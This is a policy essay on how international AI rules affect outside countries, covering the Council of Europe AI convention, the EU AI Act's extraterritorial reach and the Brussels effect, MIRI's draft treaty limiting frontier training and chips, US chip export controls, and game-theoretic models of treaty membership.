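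Article 3(1)(b) came out of one of the hardest arguments in the negotiations. The Commission wanted the convention to cover companies unless a government exempted them, while the United States wanted it to cover them only if a government chose to include them. American negotiators could accept binding rules for public agencies and their contractors because President Joe Biden's administration already had the authority to regulate them. Congress was still debating what to do about private AI, and the administration did not want to act before Congress did. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom sided with the United States.

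The EU could give way without weakening its own rules, because the AI Act was going to bind companies in the EU whatever the convention required. The Commission and many EU governments, including those of France, Germany and Spain, also cared more about attracting a wide range of countries than about writing an ambitious treaty that few would join. In return for giving way, the Commission got the requirement that each party declare its choice openly.

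The treaty's principles and obligations bind a party's private sector only if the party chooses to apply them, but a party that chooses not to must still address the risks from private-sector AI. Hoxtell's conclusion that the American, opt-in approach prevailed is therefore right about the principles and obligations, but "opt-in" makes the treaty sound a little weaker than it is.

The companies that took part, including Meta, Microsoft and IBM, do not seem to have been very worried. Business attendance at the plenary meetings fell considerably after the July 2023 draft came out. American companies expected to face no new rules, and European ones knew that the AI Act would bind them anyway. The three trade associations that wrote to Blinken in January 2024, before negotiators finished the text that March, were much more alarmed.

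### Reports without a court

Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties, where the parties will meet, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The report must cover what the party has done about public and private AI. Each party must also have at least one domestic body that oversees compliance independently and has the powers, expertise and resources to do this. The body can be an existing regulator or even an office inside a government department, if it is independent enough in practice.

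If two parties disagree about what the convention requires, they must settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention does not set up a court or anything like the WTO panel that ruled on modified crops, and it contains no fines or trade penalties. The Conference can make nonbinding recommendations on how to interpret a clause, which parties should take into account in good faith. A party can leave by sending a notice, which takes effect between three and four months later.

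### One company in three countries

As an example, a company whose software ranks job applicants could be based in Brazil, the United States or Norway. The example assumes that the convention has entered into force and that Norway has ratified it.

In Brazil, which has not signed, the convention requires nothing of the government or the company. It could still affect the company's sales abroad. If the city of Oslo wanted to buy the software, Norway would have to ensure that the city's use complied, since the convention covers public procurement. The city might then ask for documents about how the software works and what tests it has passed. The company could supply them or give up the contract. If it sold to employers in the EU, the AI Act could also apply to it, with or without the convention.

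The convention does not require parties to refuse AI from countries outside it or to charge more for it. It deals with those countries directly in only a few places, mostly to encourage parties to share information with them and help them follow its terms and join. The drafters add that this help need not be financial.

In the United States, which has signed but not ratified the treaty, the company's position would be almost the same. The narrow duty that comes with signing does not require anyone to test or document hiring software.

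If the United States did ratify, the convention would mainly affect sales to government. A federal agency that used the software to choose staff would have to follow measures that met the convention's terms. For sales to private employers, the government could declare that existing law and voluntary commitments were enough. It could also use the convention's federal clause, which lets a federal country accept obligations only as far as its division of powers allows. The federal government would then have to inform the states about the convention and encourage them to act on matters under their control, but they could refuse.

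American ratification would have been easier in 2024 than it is now. The Biden administration's executive order on AI set rules for federal agencies that fit the treaty's clause on public authorities, but the Trump administration has rescinded the order.

In Norway, the convention would cover sales to private employers too, because the Norwegian government has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies. If Norway judged that ranking applicants significantly affects their rights, someone would have to document the software, and a rejected applicant would have to be given enough information to challenge the decision. Norway might also require tests before the first sale. Those rules would presumably apply to imported software as well as the Norwegian company's.

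How much of this would be new depends on what Norwegian law already requires. In Ukraine, which has chosen other measures, the same company might face only a voluntary code. Switzerland has signed the convention but not yet ratified it. According to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026), the Swiss government is relying on the convention to shape its AI rules, and its early work includes a planned survey of where public authorities use AI and what risks that involves.

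### Too strong or too weak?

The American trade associations feared that the convention would take decisions away from elected lawmakers. European leaders' remarks probably did not reassure them. On the day the convention opened for signature, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen wrote that "Europe's AI Act is going global", according to Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe's Framework Convention*.

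The convention's text does not support von der Leyen's claim. The EU considers that the convention and the AI Act "coincide to a large extent", and it will implement the convention in the Union exclusively through the Act and other EU law. But a country outside the EU could ratify the convention without copying any article of the AI Act, and could meet many of its duties under the convention with laws it passed before chatbots became widely known.

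Ratification would still take some options away from lawmakers. A country would have to provide independent oversight of compliance and a way for people to complain when an agency's AI violated their rights. Apart from the federal clause, it could not make reservations, which are statements that exempt a state from parts of a treaty. It could pass stricter laws than the convention requires, but it could not go below the minimum without breaching the convention or leaving it. The associations were therefore right that a treaty restricts later choices, but this one restricts very few, and only in countries that ratify it.

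Civil-society groups made the opposite complaint, arguing that most of the danger comes from AI that private companies design and use, and that leaving companies out "would send a dangerous signal". The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, regretted that the draft "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports.

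The text supports the groups on most points. They had asked for explicit bans, but the convention only requires governments to consider them. Governments also decide which systems are significant enough to need safeguards, and may rely on voluntary measures for private companies. But the groups did win Article 16's requirement to assess risks and impacts, and wording that security agencies must respect international law even where the convention does not apply to them. The articles on remedies could be a real improvement for people in countries with weak rules on how officials use AI.

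The convention's weakness matters more to countries outside it than its aims do. Its leading drafters wanted to prevent harm, but in negotiations they gave up much of what might have made it burdensome. The convention is not yet in force, so nobody can have measured its effect on AI progress, but its terms give little reason to expect a large one.

The convention could still become stricter after countries join, and the EU would have a strong influence on that. It wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each of its members. If all 21 signatories ratified and the others had one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of the 47 votes. It may not get the 27 votes, since the parties must adopt the voting rules by consensus. If it fails, the Commission is to propose that the EU's members be allowed to join individually.

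A majority of parties could not impose new duties, however, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. The United States or Japan could therefore block one after joining. Parties that wanted firmer rules could write a separate protocol, but it would bind only the states that joined it.

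## Do companies outside follow foreign AI rules anyway?

Companies often follow a foreign market's rules so they can sell there, even if their own governments never accepted those rules. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect when the rules come from the European Union. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU can spread its rules this way without using international institutions or asking other nations to cooperate.

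When the Brazilian company whose software ranks job applicants sells to an employer in Paris, it has to follow EU law for that sale. It may then sell the same version in São Paulo, although nobody there requires it to, which Bradford calls the de facto Brussels effect. If Brazil's Congress passed a law modelled on the EU's, that would be the de jure Brussels effect. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* draws much the same distinction among legal reach, company habit and copying by legislatures. EU law by itself affects only the company's European business. Selling the compliant version in São Paulo also affects Brazilian users, and a Brazilian law would affect every company in the country, including those that never export.

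The EU AI Act is a domestic law and would operate without any treaty. The EU will also use it to carry out the Council of Europe's convention, but the Act entered into force almost two years before the EU ratified that treaty.

### Whom the Act covers abroad

Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies the law to any provider that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The Act also applies to foreign companies when someone uses their system's output in the EU. A firm in Manila that used AI to screen job applications for a Dutch employer would therefore come under the Act, even if the software ran only in the Philippines.

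A Kenyan company whose customers are all in Kenya has no duties under the Act, as long as nobody uses its system's output in the EU. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and systems built solely for scientific research. It does not apply to research, testing or development before a product goes on the market, except tests in real-world conditions.

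The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the duties of providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers must document how they built and tested the model, give information to companies that build products on it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers of open-source models can avoid some of the paperwork. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, so most foreign start-ups that build on existing models do not have these duties.

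The Act has stricter rules for models that pose "systemic risk", though these rules do not limit how capable a model may be. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or FLOP (single steps of arithmetic). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

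Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage applies to worldwide turnover, so a large American developer cannot treat the fine as a small cost of doing business in Europe.

### The dates now in force

In July 2026, lawmakers postponed some of the EU AI Act's most demanding rules, those for "high-risk" systems, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The dates below come mainly from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

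| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, including fines, and rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
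| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The stand-alone group includes AI for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and its rules were originally due on 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review notes. The regulated products include medical devices. A high-risk system already on the market when its rules begin will generally be covered only if its design later changes significantly.

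The Brazilian hiring company therefore has at least another year before the high-risk rules apply to it. The cost of meeting those rules could explain a fall in its European sales in 2026 only if the company had started preparing early.

### One version or two?

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) divides a company's response to new EU rules into two decisions. The company first decides whether to stay in the EU. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant version of its product everywhere or keep a separate one for the EU.

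Suppose a company earns 20 million euros a year from European sales before paying 6 million for compliance. Keeping a separate European version costs another 5 million. Selling the compliant version everywhere instead loses the company 2 million in other markets, perhaps because extra checks slow the product and some customers switch to a rival.

One global version therefore costs the company 8 million, which is less than making two versions for 11 million or giving up 20 million, so the company applies EU rules everywhere. The table shows what happens when one number changes.

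| Situation | One global version | Separate EU version | Leaving the EU | The company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 8 million | 11 million | 20 million | One global version |
| Loss elsewhere rises to 8 million | 14 million | 11 million | 20 million | Separate versions |
| EU sales bring in only 4 million | 8 million | 11 million | 4 million | Leave |

Users in the company's home country get a different product only if the company chooses one global version. They might find it slower, or they might be glad it was tested more carefully. If the company makes separate versions, they keep the old product, but the company has 11 million less to spend on other things, possibly including new products. If the company leaves Europe, they also keep the old product, and Europeans lose access.

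The company pays the 6 million for compliance whether it makes one version or two, so that cost affects only whether it stays in the EU market. A costly rule therefore does not necessarily spread further than a cheap one. Home users get the compliant version if a second version would cost the company more than it would lose by selling the compliant one outside the EU. The company could even gain from selling it there, if customers see EU compliance as a sign of quality.

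A treaty could lead a company to sell one compliant product worldwide. Suppose selling the EU-compliant version outside the EU would lose the company 8 million, while making a second version would cost 5 million. The company would then prefer two versions. If countries that account for half of the loss adopt the EU's rules under a treaty, the company loses 4 million there whatever it does. A second version would save only the other 4 million and still cost 5 million, so the company switches to one global version. Users in countries outside the treaty then get the compliant product too.

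An AI treaty could probably most plausibly affect outsiders through trade if foreign companies followed its members' rules to sell in member countries. But the parties would need to adopt nearly identical rules for products, and the Council of Europe's convention does not call for that.

### Bradford's conditions

In a 2021 interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford gives five conditions for a government to spread its rules through the market. The government needs a large consumer market, capable regulators, and the political will to make strict rules. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move elsewhere. Companies must also prefer working the same way everywhere to adapting to each market.

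Siegmann and Anderljung applied their own version of these conditions to the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. They expected companies to follow some of its rules outside Europe. They made this prediction before the EU agreed on the final law, and some of the conditions now look weaker.

The EU's market is large, and much of its AI comes from multinational companies. Companies can spread EU rules to other countries only if they sell there too, as multinationals do. A country that imports most of its AI from multinationals could therefore receive EU-compliant products even if it had no AI industry of its own, but one served mainly by local firms would see much less change.

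Regulatory capacity now looks the weakest of the five. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU's expertise to produce rules that companies could follow without too much trouble. But the Digital Omnibus attributes "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected" to late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which found that the office's planned staff and budget seemed too small for its enforcement duties. The report recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

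The EU's rules can add constraints only where they are stricter than local ones. They are stricter on many points, but Siegmann and Anderljung noted that China was regulating recommendation algorithms sooner and more strictly than the EU was likely to. The EU has also postponed its high-risk rules, which has reduced the difference between it and less strict countries, at least for now.

Bradford argues that rules need a target that can't easily move, and that consumers are less mobile than capital. A bank can move its money to escape a financial rule, but an AI company that moves its office out of Paris still has to follow EU rules to sell to Parisians. Siegmann and Anderljung add that consumers can stop buying a product if compliance makes it much more expensive or less useful. As European sales shrink, the company has less reason to stay in that market.

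Bradford thinks the last condition explains the most. Some things are legally hard to divide. For example, companies cannot complete a global merger in one country and abandon it in another. Other things are technically hard to divide, or cheaper to produce in one form. A company may also want the same brand everywhere, or may not want to tell its other customers that it takes less care of them than of Europeans.

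AI products vary a lot in how easily a company can offer different versions in different markets. A chatbot can easily show only Europeans a notice that it is an AI. But a developer that leaves certain books out of its training data to comply with EU copyright law cannot put them back for Americans without more training. Siegmann and Anderljung call such a change "early forking" because the two versions separate early in development. The company then has to maintain both.

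They thought companies were most likely to apply the rules globally for medical devices, some worker-management systems, some legal technology and some systems that categorise people by their bodies or faces. They thought this less likely for credit scoring and many government uses, where markets are more regional. The draft's high-risk rules would have covered only an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Bans were also unlikely to spread through the market, because a company can stop selling a banned product in Europe and keep selling it elsewhere.

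Later critics were more doubtful. Almada (2025), in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, argued that the Act would probably have only limited reach as a global standard, although the EU had designed it to become one. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, worried that if the Act did spread, other countries could copy its procedures for checking products without getting much of the protection the EU wanted to promote. The Act follows EU product safety law, which they think gives only limited protection to some of the values behind the Act, including fundamental rights.

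Bradford also expects the EU to rely more on cooperation where the Brussels effect does not reach its companies' important export markets, since those companies then compete with rivals that follow looser rules. Her theory therefore suggests that the EU has most reason to seek treaties with the countries its market influences least. But she thinks treaties are hard to agree on and enforce. The governments of those countries may also have little reason to join.

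### When governments copy the rules

If a government outside the EU copies the AI Act, its version will affect far more of its own companies than the Act itself does. Siegmann and Anderljung describe four reasons a government might copy it. The government may think the rules are good, or the EU may promote them in international bodies. Companies that already follow EU rules may lobby for them at home so that local rivals bear the same costs. The EU may also use trade conditions to encourage copying, but Siegmann and Anderljung considered this implausible for the AI Act at the time.

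Lobbying is the most interesting explanation because it would turn a company's commercial choice into law for everyone, but there is little evidence for it. Siegmann and Anderljung found that researchers had demonstrated it for only one EU regulation, a scheme for environmental management and auditing.

Bradford sees copying EU rules as a benefit for countries with less experienced regulators. The rules are detailed and available in many languages, so these countries can leave some of the work to a better-resourced agency. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, strongly disagrees. Its *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) objects that the EU uses market access and laws that apply abroad to spread rules "without democratic participation by those impacted".

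ITIF's objection applies more strongly to the Act's direct reach than to other countries copying it. The Manila firm had no vote on the EU's rules, but when a national legislature copies them, its own members vote, even if partly to protect trade with Europe. Privacy Laws & Business says Chile's legislature has borrowed significantly from the AI Act. The Kenyan and Ethiopian AI bills also follow the Act's method. It is hard to know how much of this the EU caused, because governments facing the same problem may write similar laws independently.

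Countries also copy selectively. China's 2021 privacy law resembles the EU's in protecting people from companies, but it does not protect them from the state. And a copied law may change little in practice. More than a dozen countries followed the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, but the directive led to little litigation even in the EU.

Copying an unfinished system is also risky. A country that adopted the AI Act's original text and timetable could now be enforcing high-risk rules that the EU itself has postponed. Its companies would then face tighter constraints at home than European companies do, and its own legislature would have to amend the law.

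### What happened under the EU's privacy law

The best measurements of the Brussels effect come from studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since May 2018. Like the AI Act, it covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. They counted how many outside companies' servers each site contacted when a page loaded, for example to show ads or track visitors. They also sorted the sites by where the owner and audience were, so they could look separately at sites with both outside the EU, to which the GDPR does not legally apply.

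Immediately after the law took effect, the number of outside servers fell by 7.6% for EU sites with EU audiences and by 2.2% for sites the law did not cover. Contacts that placed cookies, the small files that identify returning visitors, fell by 10.4% and 3.1% respectively. So the law seems to have changed behaviour beyond its legal reach, but by less than a third as much as inside the EU.

The effect beyond the EU did not last. By November 2018, sites the law did not cover were contacting considerably more outside servers than before it took effect. Their use of cookies returned to its earlier level, then fell again in late 2018, around the time two web browsers began to block tracking cookies.

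Some of the drop may also have come from website owners who mistakenly thought the GDPR applied to them, rather than from owners choosing one global version to save money. Peukert and colleagues stress that foreign owners could not be sure whether the law covered them. Other events in 2018 might have contributed too. The researchers checked whether Facebook's Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal could explain their results, and found that contacts with Facebook's servers fell much more after the GDPR than after the scandal. They still do not make strong causal claims.

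Less popular websites made most of the changes. Google and other web technology companies all lost business, but Google lost relatively less and so gained market share. A rule meant to restrain large companies can therefore strengthen the largest one, including in countries that did not make the rule.

The broadest study of the GDPR's effect on company profits is Frey and Presidente's *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (2024). It covers 276,638 patent-holding firms in 31 countries from 2011 to 2020, excluding EU firms. Frey and Presidente estimated each firm's exposure from the share of its industry's output that went to European consumers in 2010, then compared more and less exposed firms before and after the GDPR took effect.

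Across all the firms, there was no significant average effect on profits or sales. Among the technology firms most exposed to European consumers, profits were 2.1% lower, while sales did not change. The firms' extraordinary expenses rose by more than a fifth but ordinary operating expenses did not, which suggests that much of the cost came from one-off work such as updating computer systems. The effect on profits was no longer statistically significant from 2019.

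Smaller firms seem to have suffered more, though the data include too few of them to be sure. Firms in countries and industries that bought more digital products and services from EU companies also had lower profits. Frey and Presidente suggest that European suppliers passed on some of their compliance costs, which would mean that EU rules can raise a company's costs even if it sells nothing to Europeans.

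An earlier version of the study estimated much larger losses, which Tech Monitor reported as 8.1% of profits and 2.2% of sales for affected companies. The published figure is better to cite as evidence that EU rules hurt foreign companies. It is about a quarter as large for profits and applies only to the most exposed technology firms. Even for that result, Frey and Presidente do not necessarily claim that the GDPR was the cause.

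They also found that firms increased their patenting in technologies related to the GDPR. But they cite a study by Janssen and colleagues which found that the number of apps on Google Play fell after the GDPR took effect. The two results are compatible, because companies could have invented better ways to handle personal data while offering fewer new products. Neither count shows how useful the inventions or the missing apps were.

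### From websites to frontier models

Most of the AI Act is too new for studies like these. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, and the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The EU has admitted that the burden is heavier than expected, which is good evidence that companies face real costs, but it gave no figure and did not separate foreign companies from European ones.

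Delayed product launches in Europe would be hard to interpret, because a company might be responding to the AI Act, the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the EU's laws on digital markets and services might affect how large technology companies offer AI in Europe more than the AI Act would. A delay only in Europe also lets people elsewhere use the product first. It is evidence of slower adoption in the EU, and if anything it counts against the claim that EU rules hold other countries back.

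The GDPR studies mostly concern the growth of technology companies and the products they offer. The patent results provide some evidence about research, but mainly about research into compliance. None of the studies measures AI adoption or what the most capable models can do.

The AI Act could affect frontier models in other countries because a developer usually builds one expensive model and sells access to it in many places. If the developer finds a danger while testing the model for the EU and retrains it, users everywhere may get the safer version, though they may also have to wait for it. But instead of selling one version everywhere or making a separate one for Europe, a developer that expects a long wait could release the model at home first and in Europe later.

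Whether complying with these rules slows frontier capability depends on how much money and staff time it takes away from building the next model. For the largest developers, the GDPR results suggest a fairly small effect, because large firms coped best. That is only a guess, since writing a privacy notice is very different from testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The effect will also be hard to measure if all the leading developers sell in Europe, because researchers will have no unaffected group to compare them with.

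The EU AI Act does little to restrict training, the stage at which developers increase a model's capability. Developers must document training and notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold, but they can train as large a model as they like. A treaty that capped training would restrict what the Act permits, so the effects of the Act and the GDPR are weak evidence of how such a treaty would affect outsiders.

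## Would a treaty limiting frontier AI hold outsiders back or let them catch up?

No treaty yet caps the training of AI models, so predictions about how one would affect outsiders are based on draft treaties, existing controls on chip sales, and economic theory. These predictions conflict. Countries that stay out may fall behind if the parties refuse to sell them chips, but they may catch up if the parties limit only themselves.

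Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the fullest draft of such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. Their treaty would postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. No government has adopted the proposal, and the researchers acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

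### What the MIRI draft would limit

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and its parties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report it in advance, use only approved methods, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

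The ban would start at a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. It would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but developers cannot reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do.

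A cap on computing power would not stop progress by itself, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years. The parties would therefore also restrict research into better general training methods and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

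To enforce the cap, the parties would track chips. Any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because a large training run would take a long time on so few chips. They assume the chips use low-precision arithmetic and run at half their top speed, so each performs about 989 trillion operations a second, or 1.58 × 10¹⁶ for all 16.

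- Reaching 10²² FLOP takes 10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
- Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes 100 times as long, or about two years.

The largest unmonitored cluster could reach the lower threshold in about a week but would be too slow to be practical for a banned run. On the same assumptions, a country with 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. The treaty would work only if the parties could control who has large numbers of chips, including outside their own borders.

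### The terms for outsiders

Under Article I of the draft, only parties could own or operate AI chips and chip factories that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Parties would also have to help one another prevent the development of superintelligence in outside countries, or at least not interfere.

Article VI(4)(c) creates a "presumption of denial" for sales to outsiders of AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chip sales between parties would have a presumption of approval. Parties would also need authorisation to sell outsiders any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process. These include the processors in ordinary phones and laptops, so an outsider could lose access to much more than AI hardware if the treaty's technical body were strict.

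Article XII would let a party take "protective actions" against any state or other actor, whether or not it had joined the treaty, on credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence or was about to. The actions would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, parties would first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, a party could sabotage the project with a cyber operation, seize its chips, or use military force to disable or destroy its hardware.

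The draft limits this power. A party could not use it to take territory or change a government. It would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and the United States and China would review the action. But under Article II, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence. If an outsider trained a 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP language model for its schools, a party could apparently treat this as an attempt to build superintelligence.

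Parties would agree not to regard a proper protective action as aggression, but an outsider that had not agreed to this could still call the attack unlawful. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which they say may have to be pre-emptive in this case. Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and it is doubtful that a training run is one.

A country that joined and later wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. After leaving, it would still be exposed to protective actions.

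Most parties to the MIRI treaty would also have little say over its rules. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, which could amend the treaty by consensus among its own members. Any other country that joined would be agreeing in advance to changes that those two governments could make without it. An amendment to the Council of Europe's convention, by contrast, needs every party's acceptance.

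Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its political status complicates membership. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and accept inspections without formally joining, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan would then still be an outsider, and the parties would depend on it for their own chips, so they could hardly ban sales of chip-making equipment to every outsider.

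### What an outsider could still do

An outsider could do whatever its own laws and hardware allowed. Its people could keep using existing models, including those whose developers have already published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Its researchers could train small models and work on medicine, climate or robotics.

An outsider could also rent chips in a party's territory if it accepted monitoring. Scher and colleagues leave this option open, but add that parties could instead ban outsiders from renting chips or from using AI models online. For a country with no AI industry of its own, losing online access to AI models would probably do more harm than losing chip imports.

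A treaty would affect each kind of AI progress differently. An outsider could hardly reach the frontier without large numbers of new chips. Its AI companies would also struggle to grow without them, especially since AI chips typically last only a few years. Research would suffer less directly, though outside researchers would have fewer new methods to learn from if the treaty's parties stopped developing and publishing them. Adoption could continue with today's models, from which many countries still have a lot to gain.

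A treaty could delay outsiders' access to better AI even if its parties kept selling them chips. Most countries import their most capable AI from the United States or China, so if developers there stopped improving their models, importers would have to wait as long for better ones as users in those two countries.

Joining would barely slow most countries' AI progress in the near term, because they are not training anything near 10²⁴ FLOP. Members would also find it easier to buy chips than outsiders would, which Scher and colleagues intend as an incentive to join. Their draft would therefore slow down countries that refuse it by design, which is the usual complaint about such treaties.

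### What chip controls do now

The United States already uses export controls to deny advanced chips to some countries. These controls are the best available evidence of how such denial affects the countries subject to it, though they do not depend on any treaty.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. The MIRI draft would let outsiders rent monitored chips by default, so on remote access it would be less strict towards them than the US rule is towards China.

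Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that overseas access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That would be a large slowdown, but the forecast assumes a complete loss of access, and the rule had only just taken effect. Moonshot's progress might also slow less than its release schedule, because a company that releases models half as often may improve them more each time.

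DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has partly replaced American chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports the company's claim that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. This shows that being denied American chips has not kept DeepSeek from serving its users. It is much weaker evidence about training, which needs far faster connections between chips than running a finished model does.

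Together, the two cases suggest that denial slows a country that makes its own chips but does not stop it. Very few countries have a domestic chipmaker like Huawei. Under the MIRI draft, China would be a party and would also have to refuse to sell chips to outsiders. An outsider such as Brazil would then lose both American and Chinese suppliers, so China's experience probably understates how hard a joint US–Chinese embargo would hit other countries.

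A treaty might add little to the chip restrictions on a country that already faces American export controls, but nearly all of the restrictions would be new to a country that can now buy Nvidia chips freely.

### Why outsiders might catch up

Some people expect outsiders to gain from a treaty because they could keep developing frontier AI while the parties held back. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that authoritarian countries would continue if companies in democracies slowed down, and that he could see no way to persuade them to stop (Amodei, 2026). In June, Anthropic made a similar point about developers, saying that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

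Economists know this problem from climate treaties. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett asked which treaties would survive if no court could enforce them and any country could leave. He found that a treaty can attract many countries only when full cooperation would achieve little more than no cooperation. When the gains from cooperation are larger, too many countries are tempted to leave it to others.

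Suppose there are ten countries, and each would lose 3.5 by restraining its AI development. Each country's restraint makes all ten safer, which is worth 1 to each of the ten. No country would act alone, since it would lose 3.5 to gain 1.

| Countries that restrain themselves | Net gain for each of them | Gain for each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | (none left) |

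An agreement among four countries is stable, although all ten would be better off if everyone joined. If one of the four left, the other three would lose by restraining themselves and would stop, so the country that left would get nothing instead of 0.5. No fifth country would join, because its gain would fall from 4 to 1.5.

A country that joins loses 3.5 and gains 1 in extra safety, for a net loss of 2.5. If the members imposed a penalty larger than 2.5 on every outsider, each outsider would do better to join, regardless of how many others had joined. William Nordhaus proposed a club of this kind in *Climate Clubs* (2015). In his model of climate policy, coalitions without penalties were stable only if they cut emissions very little, but small trade penalties on non-members could hold together a large coalition that cut them a lot.

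Denying chips to outsiders would work like Nordhaus's penalty, but unlike a tariff, it would also reduce their ability to build the systems that worry the treaty's parties. The two predictions therefore apply to different treaties. Countries have an incentive to free-ride on a treaty that doesn't penalize them for staying out. A severe penalty might prevent this, but it would also hold back any country that still refused to join.

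Climate is an imperfect comparison, though. One country's emissions add only a little to the world's total, but Scher and colleagues think one country's superintelligence could kill everyone, including its own people. A government that agreed with them would have no reason to keep developing AI just because others had stopped. The free-riding argument assumes that outsiders see AI as a prize, or at least think they can build it safely.

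### When a country would join

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the last of their reports on AI chips with built-in controls, work out when two rival powers would keep an agreement on AI. They set the value of cooperating at 1. Winning an AI race is worth W, and losing it is worth nothing. An uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe with probability d, which is also worth nothing to either side. If a country's chance of winning is p, it does better to cooperate when

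W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

For example, they suppose winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. The left side is then 1.35 × p, so a country should cooperate unless its chance of winning is above 74%.

Aarne and Petrie use the same condition for the decision to join, except that one country may start ahead. With those figures, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would stay out, because staying out would be worth 1.08 (1.35 × 0.8) and the agreement only 1. If the leader thought the risk of catastrophe was 20%, staying out would be worth 0.96, and it would join. It would also join at the lower risk if concessions from its rival raised the agreement's value to 1.1.

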